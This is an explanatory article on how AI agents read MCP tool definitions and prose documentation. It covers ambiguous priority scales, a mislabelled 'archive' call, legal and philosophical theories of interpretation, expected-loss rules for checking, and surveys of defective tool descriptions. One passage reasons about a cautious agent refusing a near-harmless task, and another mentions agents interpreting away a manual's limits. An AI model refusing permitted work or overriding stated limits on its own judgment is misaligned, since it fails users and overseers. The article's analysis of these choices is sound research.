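# How AI agents interpret tool documentation, and how faithful interpretation can be measured

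## What tool documentation is and how an agent uses it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call a software tool, receive the result and call again until it has finished the task. A tool is a function or online service that the agent can call, such as "create calendar event". Most tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of calls through which one program uses another. The model's information about a tool comes largely from text: a name, a sentence or two of description, a list of parameters, and sometimes a manual or a written policy. The model is not normally given the tool's code.

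That text serves as a specification, but often a poor one, because its writers leave things out, write ambiguous sentences, and forget to update it when they change the software. A programmer who runs into such a problem can test the call and correct the code before anyone relies on it. An agent may run into it in the middle of a live task, and whatever the agent assumes goes straight into a call that could change someone's real calendar or bank account. Research on how agents interpret tool documentation covers what they do in these situations and how to tell whether they read the text faithfully.

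### One tool call from start to finish

Agents and tools need a common format for exchanging this information. A widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which tool servers present their tools to agents. The AI company Anthropic proposed it, and *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among its adopters. A July announcement of a new version put downloads of the standard's main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

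*Tools* (2026), the page of the Model Context Protocol standard that governs tools, describes an exchange between two programs, a server that offers the tools and a client that is part of the agent's software. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a tool definition for each one, usually consisting of a name, a prose description and a schema for the parameters. In the standard's weather example, the name is "get_weather", the description is "Get current weather information for a location", and the schema has one required parameter, a location, with the note "City name or zip code".

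The client then places these definitions next to the user's request in the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Hasan and colleagues describe a user who asks for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025. The model picks a tool called "get_financial_statement" and fills in two arguments: "AAPL" as the stock symbol and "quarterly_income_statement" as the type of statement. The user typed neither string. Between reading the definition and writing the call, the model had to interpret the definition, using what it already knew about companies and stock markets to work out which values the tool required.

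Next the client sends the call, and the server checks the input and runs the tool. If a check fails, the server can return an error message that helps the model try again, such as one stating that the departure date must be in the future. Under the July 2026 version, the server can also request more input from the user, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, before it completes the call. Otherwise the result goes back through the client into the model's context, and the model calls another tool or answers the user.

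Information can also be lost when a tool's result is sent back to the model. According to the developer reference for Todoist, a task-list application, different MCP clients pass different parts of the same result to the model. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared results through four common agent frameworks and found 13 cases in which a valid result no longer met the needs of a particular downstream program. Some cases involved the marker that distinguishes success from error. Patodiya designed the results to expose such problems, so the count doesn't show how often they occur in practice. Still, an agent can read everything it receives correctly and lack part of what the server sent.

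### What a program can check and what only a reader can

The definition below follows the format MCP specifies. Its priority field is modeled on one used in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) in an experiment on tools that change without notice.

```json
{
  "name": "set_priority",
  "description": "Set the priority of a task.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
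      "task_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the task."
      },
      "priority": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 4,
        "description": "Priority level."
      }
    },
    "required": ["task_id", "priority"]
  }
}
```

Everything under "inputSchema" belongs to the schema, the machine-readable part of the definition. A program can check calls against the schema and reject any that don't match. This check doesn't cover the descriptions inside the schema, which are written in ordinary English.

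| Part of the definition | What a program can check | What only a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A tool with this name exists | This is the right tool for the request |
| Description | Nothing about its meaning | What the tool does |
| task_id | The call includes it, as text | It belongs to the task the user meant |
| priority | It is a whole number from 1 to 4 | Which number is the most urgent |

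Suppose a user asks the agent to give a task the highest priority. Calls with 1 and 4 both satisfy the schema, and the server accepts either, but one of them does the opposite of what the user asked. A wrong call that the tool accepts without reporting an error is a silent failure, and the agent has no more reason to doubt it than to doubt a correct call. Because the definition does not specify which end of the scale is highest, the model falls back on a default reading, the meaning it assumes when the documentation does not provide one.

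The tool's developer could have prevented this problem with an enum, which is a list in the schema of all the values a parameter accepts. If the field took "highest", "high", "medium" and "low" instead of four integers, the model could see what each value meant, and a program could reject anything else. Xu and colleagues recommend such an enum, or at least a field description that explains the integers. An enum of the bare numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would not help, because it would leave their meaning unexplained.

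Not every rule fits into a schema. In its advice to tool builders, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard gives the example of a shop server whose baskets expire after 24 hours without activity, and suggests stating the limit in the tool's description so that the model can see it. A call that uses an expired basket will fail even if it matches the schema. A rule that an author states in prose but not in the schema is a prose-only constraint. MCP does not require authors to state such rules, since the November 2025 version of the protocol's own schema, which Docs.rs reproduces, requires only a name and an input schema for each tool. It treats the description as optional, something "like a 'hint' to the model".

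### The priority problem in deployed software

The difficulty with the priority field also occurs in real products. Todoist's API documentation defines priority as a number from 1 to 4, with 4 for very urgent. The same entry warns developers that "very urgent is the priority 1 on clients", meaning in the apps people use. Todoist's user help pages are consistent with this, listing p1, p2 and p3 as keyboard shortcuts and priority 4 as the default for new tasks. So when a user tells an agent to "make this p1", the agent should send 4 to the API. If it sends 1, the task gets the lowest priority.

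Third-party software for Todoist does not settle the direction of the priority scale either. Xu and colleagues compared Todoist's API reference with two MCP servers and found that 1 is the highest priority in some places and 4 in others. Another server, listed on Glama as *Todoist MCP Server*, gives the range in its field description as "from 1 (normal) to 4 (urgent)", which is enough for a careful reader to work out the direction.

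General knowledge of software is little help, because conventions differ between products. Hornbill's *taskPriorityType* runs from 1 for the highest priority to 9 for the lowest, with 0 for undefined, and lists the meaning of every number. In the *Priorities* of Zammad, a support-ticket system, 1 is low and 3 is high. Xu and colleagues point out a similar difference for days of the week: day 0 is Monday in a standard Python function, but Sunday in the corresponding JavaScript function and in the scheduling format of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems. A model given an integer from 0 to 6 with only the note "Day of the week." therefore has to guess which day 0 is.

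### Four things that can come apart

When an agent sets the wrong priority, it may not have misunderstood the documentation. For the call to work as it should, four things have to agree: the tool author's intent, the wording of the documentation, the software's behavior, and the agent's interpretation of that wording.

Suppose an author intends 4 to be the highest priority and builds the software that way, but writes only "Priority level" in the documentation. The agent assumes that 1 is the highest and sends 1. The agent guessed wrong, and perhaps it should have checked, but its guess didn't contradict the text, because the author never wrote down which number was highest.

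If the author adds "4 is the highest" and the agent still sends 1, the agent has misread the document in the strict sense, because it acted on a meaning that the text, fairly read, does not support. If the text gives 4 as the highest and the agent sends 4, the task can still end up at the bottom of the list because the service reversed its scale last month and nobody corrected the page. In that case the agent read the text correctly. The same result can come from a programming mistake that reverses the scale even though the text gives the author's meaning accurately. The software then matches neither the text nor the author's intent.

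All of these produce a task with the wrong priority, so the stored task alone doesn't show whether the agent or the documentation's author was careless. A correct priority is just as ambiguous, because an agent that happens to assume 4 will succeed with only the description "Priority level." and will look the same as an agent that searched the manual. Any measurement of interpretation has to separate these cases, usually by controlling the text and the software so that only the agent's reading can vary.

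### Kinds of defect

The defects in tool documentation fall into four kinds, and an agent has a different chance of noticing each.

A text is ambiguous when its wording supports more than one reading. "Priority from 1 to 4, in order of importance" is ambiguous because 1 could be the most or the least important. A text is incomplete when it leaves out something the caller needs, as "Priority level." does. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Hasan and colleagues discuss a tool for historical share prices whose description told the caller to use a period "or use start and end", but did not define start and end as parameters or give a date format. That description is unclear because it is incomplete. An agent that looks for either problem can find it in the text.

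Two statements contradict each other when they are about the same thing and cannot both be true. For example, a tool description might make 1 the highest priority while the field description below it runs from "1 (normal)" to "4 (urgent)". The Todoist interfaces number priorities differently, but this is not necessarily a contradiction, because a server can convert one numbering into the other and each text may be right about its own numbers. An agent with two such texts in its context can still make a mistake by applying one interface's numbers to the other. It can notice a conflict only if it has both passages in context; if it reads only one, the instruction will seem clear.

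Finally, documentation can be clear and complete but false, either because the author made a mistake or because the software has changed since. For example, a manual may still give 1 as the highest priority after the service has reversed the scale. Documentation can also be out of date for just a few minutes. The current Model Context Protocol standard lets a server specify how long clients may keep a copy of its tool list, and the published example uses five minutes. A client that relies on its copy and has not subscribed to notices of changes can show the model an old definition until that time runs out.

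An agent can discover that documentation is false only from how the software behaves. It may get an error message, or it can do a read-back, which means fetching the stored result after the call to check that it is what the user wanted. Rereading the documentation more carefully does not help, because nothing in the text indicates the error. Hasan and colleagues use the software engineering term "smells" for recurring flaws in tool descriptions, and found at least one in nearly every description they examined.

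### Specification and prompt at once

Unlike documentation for programmers, which only informs, a tool description is both a specification and a prompt, as Hasan and colleagues observe. It sets out how the tool behaves and which arguments are valid, and its presence in the model's context also changes what the model does. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls tool schemas "behavioral instructions". Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose evaluation software grades this kind of text. MCP's own schema uses the milder word "hint" for the same effect.

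The share-price tool shows both roles. In a scenario that Hasan and colleagues describe, a team builds a finance assistant on the tool, and early requests such as "show the last month of prices" go well. Then users ask about narrower stretches of time, such as around last March. The model cannot tell how to write a start and an end date, so it keeps using the period parameter, which often fetches several years of prices. Responses slow down and costs rise. The team switches to a version of the server whose description names "start_date" and "end_date" and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd, and the model begins to request only the dates it needs. The scenario is an illustration, not a measurement. Fetching several years of prices was a valid use of the tool, but the original description made it easy to request a period and hard to request specific dates.

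A tool definition is a good specification if it is true and complete, and a good prompt if the model behaves well after reading it, so it can succeed as one and fail as the other. An author who adds every exception and edge case improves the specification, but the definition may go into the context repeatedly during a session, taking up limited space and adding to the cost of each step. An author who writes "Always use this tool first" may get the behaviour they want while telling the model nothing about what the tool does. Attackers can exploit the same influence by writing deceptive descriptions, but that is a computer security problem, and the concern here is honest but imperfect descriptions.

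## What it means to interpret a document faithfully

Judging whether an agent misread a tool's documentation requires a standard of correct reading. The four candidates are the literal text, the author's purpose, the software's actual behaviour, and the user's interests. These usually lead to the same reading.

A tool's description can differ from what the tool does. For example, a records system has a call named "archive_record", with the description "Archives the record." A user asks an agent to clear a finished contract off the active list, and would want the contract back if a dispute came up. The agent makes the call, and the software permanently deletes the contract.

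### Four standards and one deleted contract

The agent did nothing wrong according to the literal text, because "archive" in ordinary English means to store something away. The best argument for judging an interpretation by the literal text is that the words are the one thing the author and agent are certain to share. Anyone can later compare the agent's reading with them, and an author who knows that readers will take the words at face value can write accordingly. The drawback is that the words alone are often not enough to determine the meaning, as with "Priority level."

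Judged by the author's purpose, the agent was right if the developer meant storage and the deletion is a programming mistake, but wrong if the developer's team has always used "archive" for permanent removal. The argument for this standard is that people write to communicate something, and a reader who understands what they meant can see past a badly chosen word or a missing exception. But an outsider could not be sure of a team's private jargon, and the agent usually has no way to ask.

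The software's behaviour doesn't determine what its manual means. If it did, no manual could be false. When a manual said that a call "archives the record" and the call deleted it, "archives" would simply mean "deletes" in that system. Programmers don't treat documents that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a specification gives the conditions under which a program is correct, and a program that fails to meet them has a bug. The case for using behaviour as the standard is that someone about to make a call needs to know what will happen, and a manual that predicts this badly is a bad manual.

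Finally, the user's interest is a poor test of whether an agent has read the manual faithfully, even though the agent works for the user, not the developer, and reads the manual to serve the user. The user lost a contract, but if they had not cared about it, the same call, based on the same understanding of the same sentence, would have passed. An agent could also "interpret" away any limit in the manual that was inconvenient for its user.

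| Standard | The developer meant storage, and the deletion is a bug | The developer's team uses "archive" for permanent removal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal text | Agent was right | Agent was right |
| Author's purpose | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
| Software's behaviour | Agent was wrong | Agent was wrong |
| User's interest | Agent was wrong | Agent was wrong |

These standards can serve different purposes. The text, read in light of what its author was evidently trying to convey, is the natural standard for judging whether the agent read correctly. The software's behaviour determines whether the document is true. The user's interest determines how much harm a mistake would do, and therefore how careful the agent should be before it acts. By these standards, the agent read the manual correctly in both columns, and the error was in the manual. Whether the agent should have checked anyway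 depends on the stakes.

### What an author implies

A reader has to infer an author's purpose. The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the classic account of how people do this in conversation, and it separates what a speaker states from what the speaker implies. In one of its examples, a driver beside a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks this. He can do so because people presume that others in a conversation are cooperating. Grice spelled out this presumption as a set of maxims, which say that speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, avoid stating what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be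 clear.

The same reasoning applies to tool descriptions. If the records system also has a call named "delete_record", a reader can infer that archived records survive, because a cooperative developer would be unlikely to supply two calls with different verbs for the same permanent deletion. This inference is weaker than a plain statement because an author can cancel it without contradiction, as in "Archives the record for 30 days, then deletes it."

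Grice's theory fits documentation badly when something has been left out. Grice imagines someone planning a holiday who asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the traveller needs, and the best explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. By the same reasoning, the description "Priority level." would imply that the developer didn't know which end of the scale was the highest, which is absurd. More likely the developer never thought about it. Hasan and colleagues found that unstated limitations and unexplained parameters are widespread in tool descriptions, so a reader can infer little from an omission.

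Grice also requires that both parties share the relevant context and know that they share it. A developer who writes a tool description often doesn't know which model will read it or which other tools that model will have, so the contrast between "archive" and "delete" may be unintended if two developers chose the words separately.

A formal result supports caution about reading too much into an author's choices. When a robot learns a goal from a person, it can assume the person is just pursuing the goal when they are deliberately teaching it, or assume they are teaching when they are just pursuing it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in a game where the person and robot share the payoff, the second mistake always leads to worse results than the first. The proof doesn't cover manuals, but hurried developers who write them are probably closer to the person who isn't teaching.

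### Cases the author never considered

Sometimes there is no purpose to infer, because the author had no view. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrated this with a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars might or might not be. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the answer doesn't follow from logic and someone has to decide.

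Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he traced it both to the vagueness of language and to lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of facts. They haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park never weighed a child's pleasure in an electric toy car against other visitors' peace and quiet. The tool description "Deletes inactive accounts" has the same kind of gap. It clearly covers an account that nobody has touched for five years, but it's unclear whether it covers one that receives a payment every month though its owner never logs in. The developer may never have imagined that case.

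Hart argued that rules for interpreting other rules help only up to a point, because they also consist of general words. They may still narrow the range of readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising initial results from prompts modelled on the interpretive principles that courts use.

Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same journal, thought that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether a rule against vehicles in the park would exclude a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some residents wanted to mount on a pedestal there as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was challenging the core of the rule's meaning, since the truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, also imagined a law against sleeping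 in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would have been unfaithful to the law.

Fuller's railway station example is the strongest case for purpose over wording, and it applies to tools too. Suppose an email tool's documentation says "Call once per customer", evidently so that nobody gets two welcome messages. If the first call fails before any message is sent, a second call violates the wording but serves the purpose. However, Fuller's judge knows what railway stations are for and can hear both sides, while an agent may have only one sentence to go on. When the wording and the apparent purpose conflict, an agent has better grounds for treating the document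 as unclear than for acting on its own theory of the purpose.

An agent also differs from a court in that its decision about the word "archive" doesn't change the software, whereas a court's ruling can settle what a rule means from then on. But the agent has an advantage, because it can often test its interpretation. Hart called facts "dumb" because a toy car can't announce whether it is a vehicle. To find out what "archive" does, an agent can create a dummy record, archive it, and try to fetch it back.

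### Contracts and rewards as incomplete instructions

Economists and lawyers face a related problem, because nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to reward functions, the numerical scores some AI systems use to judge how good each outcome is. The paper matches the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in rewards. Designers can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, some conditions are impossible to describe or implement, and designers may leave a gap on purpose, planning to revise it later. All of these reasons also apply to tool descriptions.

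People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom add implied terms to the written ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A human worker with an equally narrow contract walks around it, because she knows that courts, employers and other people would hold her responsible for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could simply program in the implied terms, because they vary with the circumstances. For example, if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the vase may not matter.

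For the agent that has a contract to archive, the relevant implied term is part of the user's request. The user wants the list cleared without destroying anything they might need, and that term applies regardless of what the manual contains.

A paper from the previous year has a more precise method for reading an incomplete instruction. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe Alice, an engineer who builds a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward contains no sensible score for it. A robot that takes the reward as the definition of what Alice wants may drive straight into lava. The authors propose that Rob should treat the reward as evidence of what she wants, produced by a fallible designer with a particular environment in mind. Their model is roughly this:

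P(stated reward | true goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each possible goal is her true one, given the reward she wrote. Since Alice's environment had no lava, a goal that penalises lava and a goal that ignores it explain her choice equally well, so Rob can't learn anything about lava from her reward. Rob stays uncertain and can plan cautiously by going around the lava, or ask for help. In the paper's simulated grid worlds, this approach avoided the lava, while a literal reading of the reward led through it.

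One can write the same inference for documentation:

P(reading | text) ∝ P(the author would write this text | reading) × P(reading)

A developer would be about as likely to write "Priority level." if 1 were the highest priority as if 4 were. The text therefore gives the agent no reason to change its prior belief, and any confidence in the answer comes from the model's default reading. Suppose the agent initially believes there is a 30% chance that 1 is the highest, and then reads "from 1 (normal) to 4 (urgent)". If developers are a hundred times more likely to write this when 4 is the highest than when 1 is, the 30% falls to less than half a percent.

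### Describing a tool and directing an agent

Both analogies are limited because contracts and rewards direct an agent, whereas a manual mostly describes a tool. Rob is trying to find out what Alice wants, and Alice both wrote the reward and is the person Rob serves. A tool's developer is usually not the person the agent serves, and can also be wrong about the software. An agent that understood exactly what the developer meant by "archives the record" could still delete the contract if the tool actually deletes records.

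*Computational Intention*, a paper on the philosophy of computer science, uses the phrase "direction of governance" for the relation between things such as specifications and programs. A specification governs the program, so when they disagree the program is wrong. If the text is instead a description written after the program, the program governs and the text should be corrected. Tool documentation is often both specification and description. When a tool doesn't behave as documented, the developers may well regard the behavior as a bug and fix it next week, but the agent has to act on the software as it is today.

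Hart made a similar distinction between laws. Criminal laws are like commands, while the rules for making a will or a contract have the form "if you wish to do this, here is the way to do it". Most tool documentation is like the second kind, and an agent doesn't disobey it by not using a tool. But some sentences in it are commands, such as "Confirm with the customer before issuing a refund." Instruction files and company policies are mostly commands, so the theory of contracts applies to them more directly.

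Within these limits, an agent interprets a document faithfully if it follows the instructions that are clear, and checks or asks about unclear ones when the stakes warrant it. An instruction is clear if a competent reader would understand it after considering its context and evident purpose. This definition does not settle when the stakes warrant a check.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let r be a possible reading of the document and p(r) the probability that it is right. Let L(a, r) be the loss if the agent takes action a and r is the right reading. An agent that has to guess should choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

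cost of the best guess = min over a of Σ p(r) L(a, r)

If a check would show an agent which reading is correct, and the agent could then act without loss, the check is worth making whenever it would cause less loss than the agent expects from acting on its best guess. If some loss would remain even with the correct reading, the check is worth making only when it would cause less loss than it is expected to prevent.

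In the priority example, suppose the agent believes with 70% probability that 4 is the highest priority, and that sending the wrong priority means a loss of 10. Sending 4 then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and sending 1 has an expected loss of 7, so 4 is the better guess. If checking first means a loss of 1, it still saves 2 on average. If the chance of misreading is only 5%, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, so the agent should go ahead without checking. But if there is a 5% chance that "archive" means irreversible deletion, with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50 and the agent should check.

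| Chance of misreading | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from the call | Cost of check | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 1 | Check |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | Check |

The agent can also decline to make the call. Suppose leaving the contract on the active list carries a loss of 5, because the user's request goes undone. If the agent can't check, leaving the contract alone is better than making a call with an expected loss of 50, so a cautious agent would refuse a task that is almost certainly harmless. Checking is better still. In 95% of cases the agent learns that the call is safe and makes it, and in the other 5% it leaves the contract alone, for an average loss of 0.25 plus 1 for the check.

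Hart described a similar balance in the law of negligence, without numbers. Reasonable care means taking precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else. Stopping to look and listen for traffic usually delays a driver only slightly, but even a slight delay is serious if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

This assumes that the check can provide the answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the decision after the answer, minus the value of acting now, and subtracts a penalty for asking. If no possible answer would change the agent's beliefs, or if the answer would change its beliefs but not its action, the first two terms are equal and only the penalty is left. An agent that rereads "Priority level." still has a 30% chance of being wrong, and rereading raises its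 total expected loss from 3 to 4.

A search that might find the answer is worthwhile only if its chance of success is high enough. Suppose reading a longer manual carries a penalty of 1. If the manual has a 50% chance of settling the direction of the scale, reading it saves 1.5 on average, so it is worthwhile. At a 25% chance, reading it saves only 0.75 on average, so it is not worthwhile.

So the agent has to consider where it could find the answer. The user knows whether the contract matters but may not know what "archive" does in this system. The agent could learn that by testing it on a dummy record, though the test wouldn't show what the user wants. For the priority field, the agent could check the number on a task that the user has already marked as urgent.

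### Objections to the rule

The rule requires probabilities, and a model's estimates of them may be inaccurate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn that the probabilities a language model assigns to text often shift with irrelevant features such as typos and length. They have the model score each hypothesis in words instead, which may help but doesn't guarantee accuracy. An agent that estimates a 2% chance of misreading when the true chance is 30% will expect a loss of 0.2, skip the check, and lose 3 on average.

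When the stakes are moderate, an agent can misjudge its chance of misreading a document and still act correctly. If acting on a misreading is 10 times as bad as checking, the agent should check whenever the chance of misreading exceeds 10%, so an agent that estimates 20% when the truth is 40% still makes the right choice. If acting on a misreading is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and probably no model can reliably tell 0.05% from 0.5%. For irreversible actions, always requiring a check is easier to defend than calculating whether one is needed. This rule also offers some protection against a worse failure, in which the agent never thinks of the right reading and so gives it no probability.

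Another objection is that an agent that keeps asking questions is a nuisance. Dong and colleagues therefore include a penalty for the user's time and effort. They criticise the common alternative, a fixed confidence threshold, because it doesn't change with the stakes. In one of their tests, the agent played guessing games in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold.

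An agent that asks selectively can be more accurate than one that asks about everything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested agents on simulated household tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, their method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it satisfied roughly as many preferences as that agent while asking one eleventh as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. That is sensible when mistakes are easy to correct, but not when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a contract.

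These experiments used simulated users and concerned what the user wanted, not what a manual meant. They support weighing the value of an answer against the burden of asking for it, but they don't establish how much to value a real user's attention. That burden probably grows over a long session. Someone who has approved forty routine requests may approve the forty-first without reading it, so the question takes some of their attention without settling anything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs unclear tasks with versions in which the agent should go ahead, so it can measure whether agents ask when the answer matters to the action, not just how often they ask.

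## Surveys of how often tool documentation is defective

Checking before acting is more worthwhile if documentation is often defective. Researchers have tried to measure how often it is, first by asking programmers and more recently by having language models grade thousands of tool descriptions. Their published rates range from about 10% to 100%, largely because they count different things as defects.

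### What programmers complained about

Uddin and Robillard (2015), in *How API Documentation Fails*, surveyed 323 software professionals at IBM. They asked 69 people for examples of good and bad API documentation, and sorted the bad ones into ten types of problem. Six concerned content, such as incompleteness and obsolete information, and four concerned presentation, such as bloat. They then asked another 254 developers and architects how often they had encountered each problem in the past three months and how severe it was.

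Ambiguity, incompleteness and incorrectness were the worst problems. Among respondents with an opinion, 26.5% met ambiguity frequently. Incorrect content was rarer, but those who met it tended to rate it as severe or as a "blocker", meaning that they gave up and picked another API. Only content problems were blockers, and each of the six was a blocker for at least one respondent. Uddin and Robillard point out that only people who know the software's internals well can fix the worst problems, and those people are often busy with other work.

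These results rank the problems by how much they bothered programmers. They don't show what share of documents had a defect, since respondents picked the examples from memory.

### Grading 856 tool descriptions

Hasan and colleagues graded the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers that earlier benchmark studies had used. They identified six components of a good description from Anthropic's official guidance and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts, research articles and Reddit discussions.

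Three small language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. An average below 3 counted as a smell. For example, the models scored the description of the "airbnb_search" tool 3, 2 and 3 on purpose, an average of about 2.7, so its statement of purpose counted as unclear.

| Component | What earns a 3 | Tools scoring below 3 |
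|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A basic explanation, without details of behaviour or output | 56% |
| Guidelines | An implied context for use, without explicit boundaries | 89.3% |
| Limitations | A vague or incomplete statement of limits | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | Basic information, without the effect on behaviour | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Two to three sentences, somewhat complete | 79.1% |
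| Examples | An even mix of description and examples | 77.9% |

Of the descriptions, 97.1% had at least one smell, and 25 tools had none. Of the 376 tools with a clear purpose, only 89 also had adequate guidance on when and how to use them. PayPal's own "create_invoice" tool, whose description was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link," was among the low scorers.

Official organisations maintain 23 of the servers in the sample, including PayPal's, and independent developers maintain the other 80. Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any component. With so few official servers, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to trust a description more because a large company wrote it.

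### What the rubric counts as a defect

A smell is a sign of possible trouble, not necessarily a fault. The description of the weather tool in the Model Context Protocol standard is one short sentence that gives no limitations or advice on when to use the tool, so it would fail at least three components of this rubric. An agent asked for the weather in Paris would probably still call the tool correctly.

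The smells also overlap. A single sentence has little room for guidelines, limitations and parameters, so one decision to write briefly can produce four or five smells. Even the score for examples partly measures brevity, because a description without examples can get full marks if its prose is sufficient on its own. The most common smell is unstated limitations, but limitations are also the component with the least support in the literature. Apart from Anthropic's guidance, only two of the 15 sources recommended stating them.

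The rule for parameters is particularly strict. A description scores 1 if its parameters are "not explained or only provided in schema form". Read literally, this rule would fail a priority field with an enum of named levels unless the tool's main description also explained the field, even though the model can read the enum in the schema. Some of the 84.3% may therefore be tools whose developers sensibly explained the parameters in the schema.

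The rubric can also miss serious defects. The judges didn't see the tools' code, so a long, well-organised but false description could score 5 on everything.

Hasan and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores, to measure agreement among the three judges. It was between 0.76 and 0.90 for five of the components and 0.62 for examples. They used no human raters for the scores, arguing that language models are the ones that read tool descriptions. That is a reasonable argument for using models as judges, but grading a description against a checklist is a different task from using the tool. The agreement shows that the three models apply the checklist similarly, but not whether a low score leads to errors. Hasan and colleagues investigated that separately by rewriting descriptions and running agents on them.

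### Comparing descriptions with code

A survey has to compare tool descriptions with the software to find false ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers from public sources in March 2025 and extracted their tools' descriptions and code. GPT-4o mini compared each description with the matching code and listed any problems, adding a new category whenever a problem didn't resemble earlier ones. This produced 18 categories, which the researchers grouped under four headings.

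| Heading | Smells and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning 3,449; unclear boundaries 1,137; undeclared behaviour 931; non-existent behaviour 572; wrong parameter type 203; inconsistent behaviour 72 |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names 7,894; confusing description of function 3,572; no conditions for use 2,972; confusing conditions for use 1,583 |
| Completeness | No description of return values 3,093; no description of parameters 1,285; missing side effects 773; no parameter type 14 |
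| Conciseness | Irrelevant details 2,904; overuse of technical terms 467; useless qualifiers 324; repeated description of function 154 |

The largest count, for repeated tool names, is also the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues give "read_file" and "get_data" as typical of the generic names that developers choose. Such a name may be accurate, and it causes trouble only when an agent has two servers that both use it.

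Wang and colleagues report that repeated names affect about 73% of the corpus, but that percentage is questionable. They divide the number of cases by the number of servers, even though one server can have many tools. They also divide by all 10,831 servers, including 2,436 that they classed as "Invalid" when sorting by programming language.

The 3,449 wrong parameter meanings are more worrying, because an agent can't always detect a false statement by reading the definition. The accuracy of this count depends on whether GPT-4o mini interpreted the code correctly, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often human reviewers agreed with its labels.

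The two surveys differ widely on how often developers fail to explain parameters. Hasan and colleagues found opaque parameters in 84.3% of tools. Wang and colleagues found 1,285 cases with no parameter description. Even if each case came from a different server, they would affect at most 12% of the servers surveyed. The surveys used different samples and different criteria. Hasan and colleagues counted weak explanations as well as missing ones, and gave lower scores to explanations that appeared only in the schema.

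In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code. They call a tool inconsistent if it doesn't do what its description claims, or if running it has effects that the description doesn't disclose. In one of their examples, a tool described only as looking up the weather also stores the city in the user's history and sends the query to an analytics service.

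A language model asked to confirm that a tool matches its documentation may overlook small discrepancies, while one asked to find a mismatch may report discrepancies that don't exist. Shi and colleagues therefore used both prompts on every tool, with a third step to settle disagreements, and report that this reduced both kinds of error.

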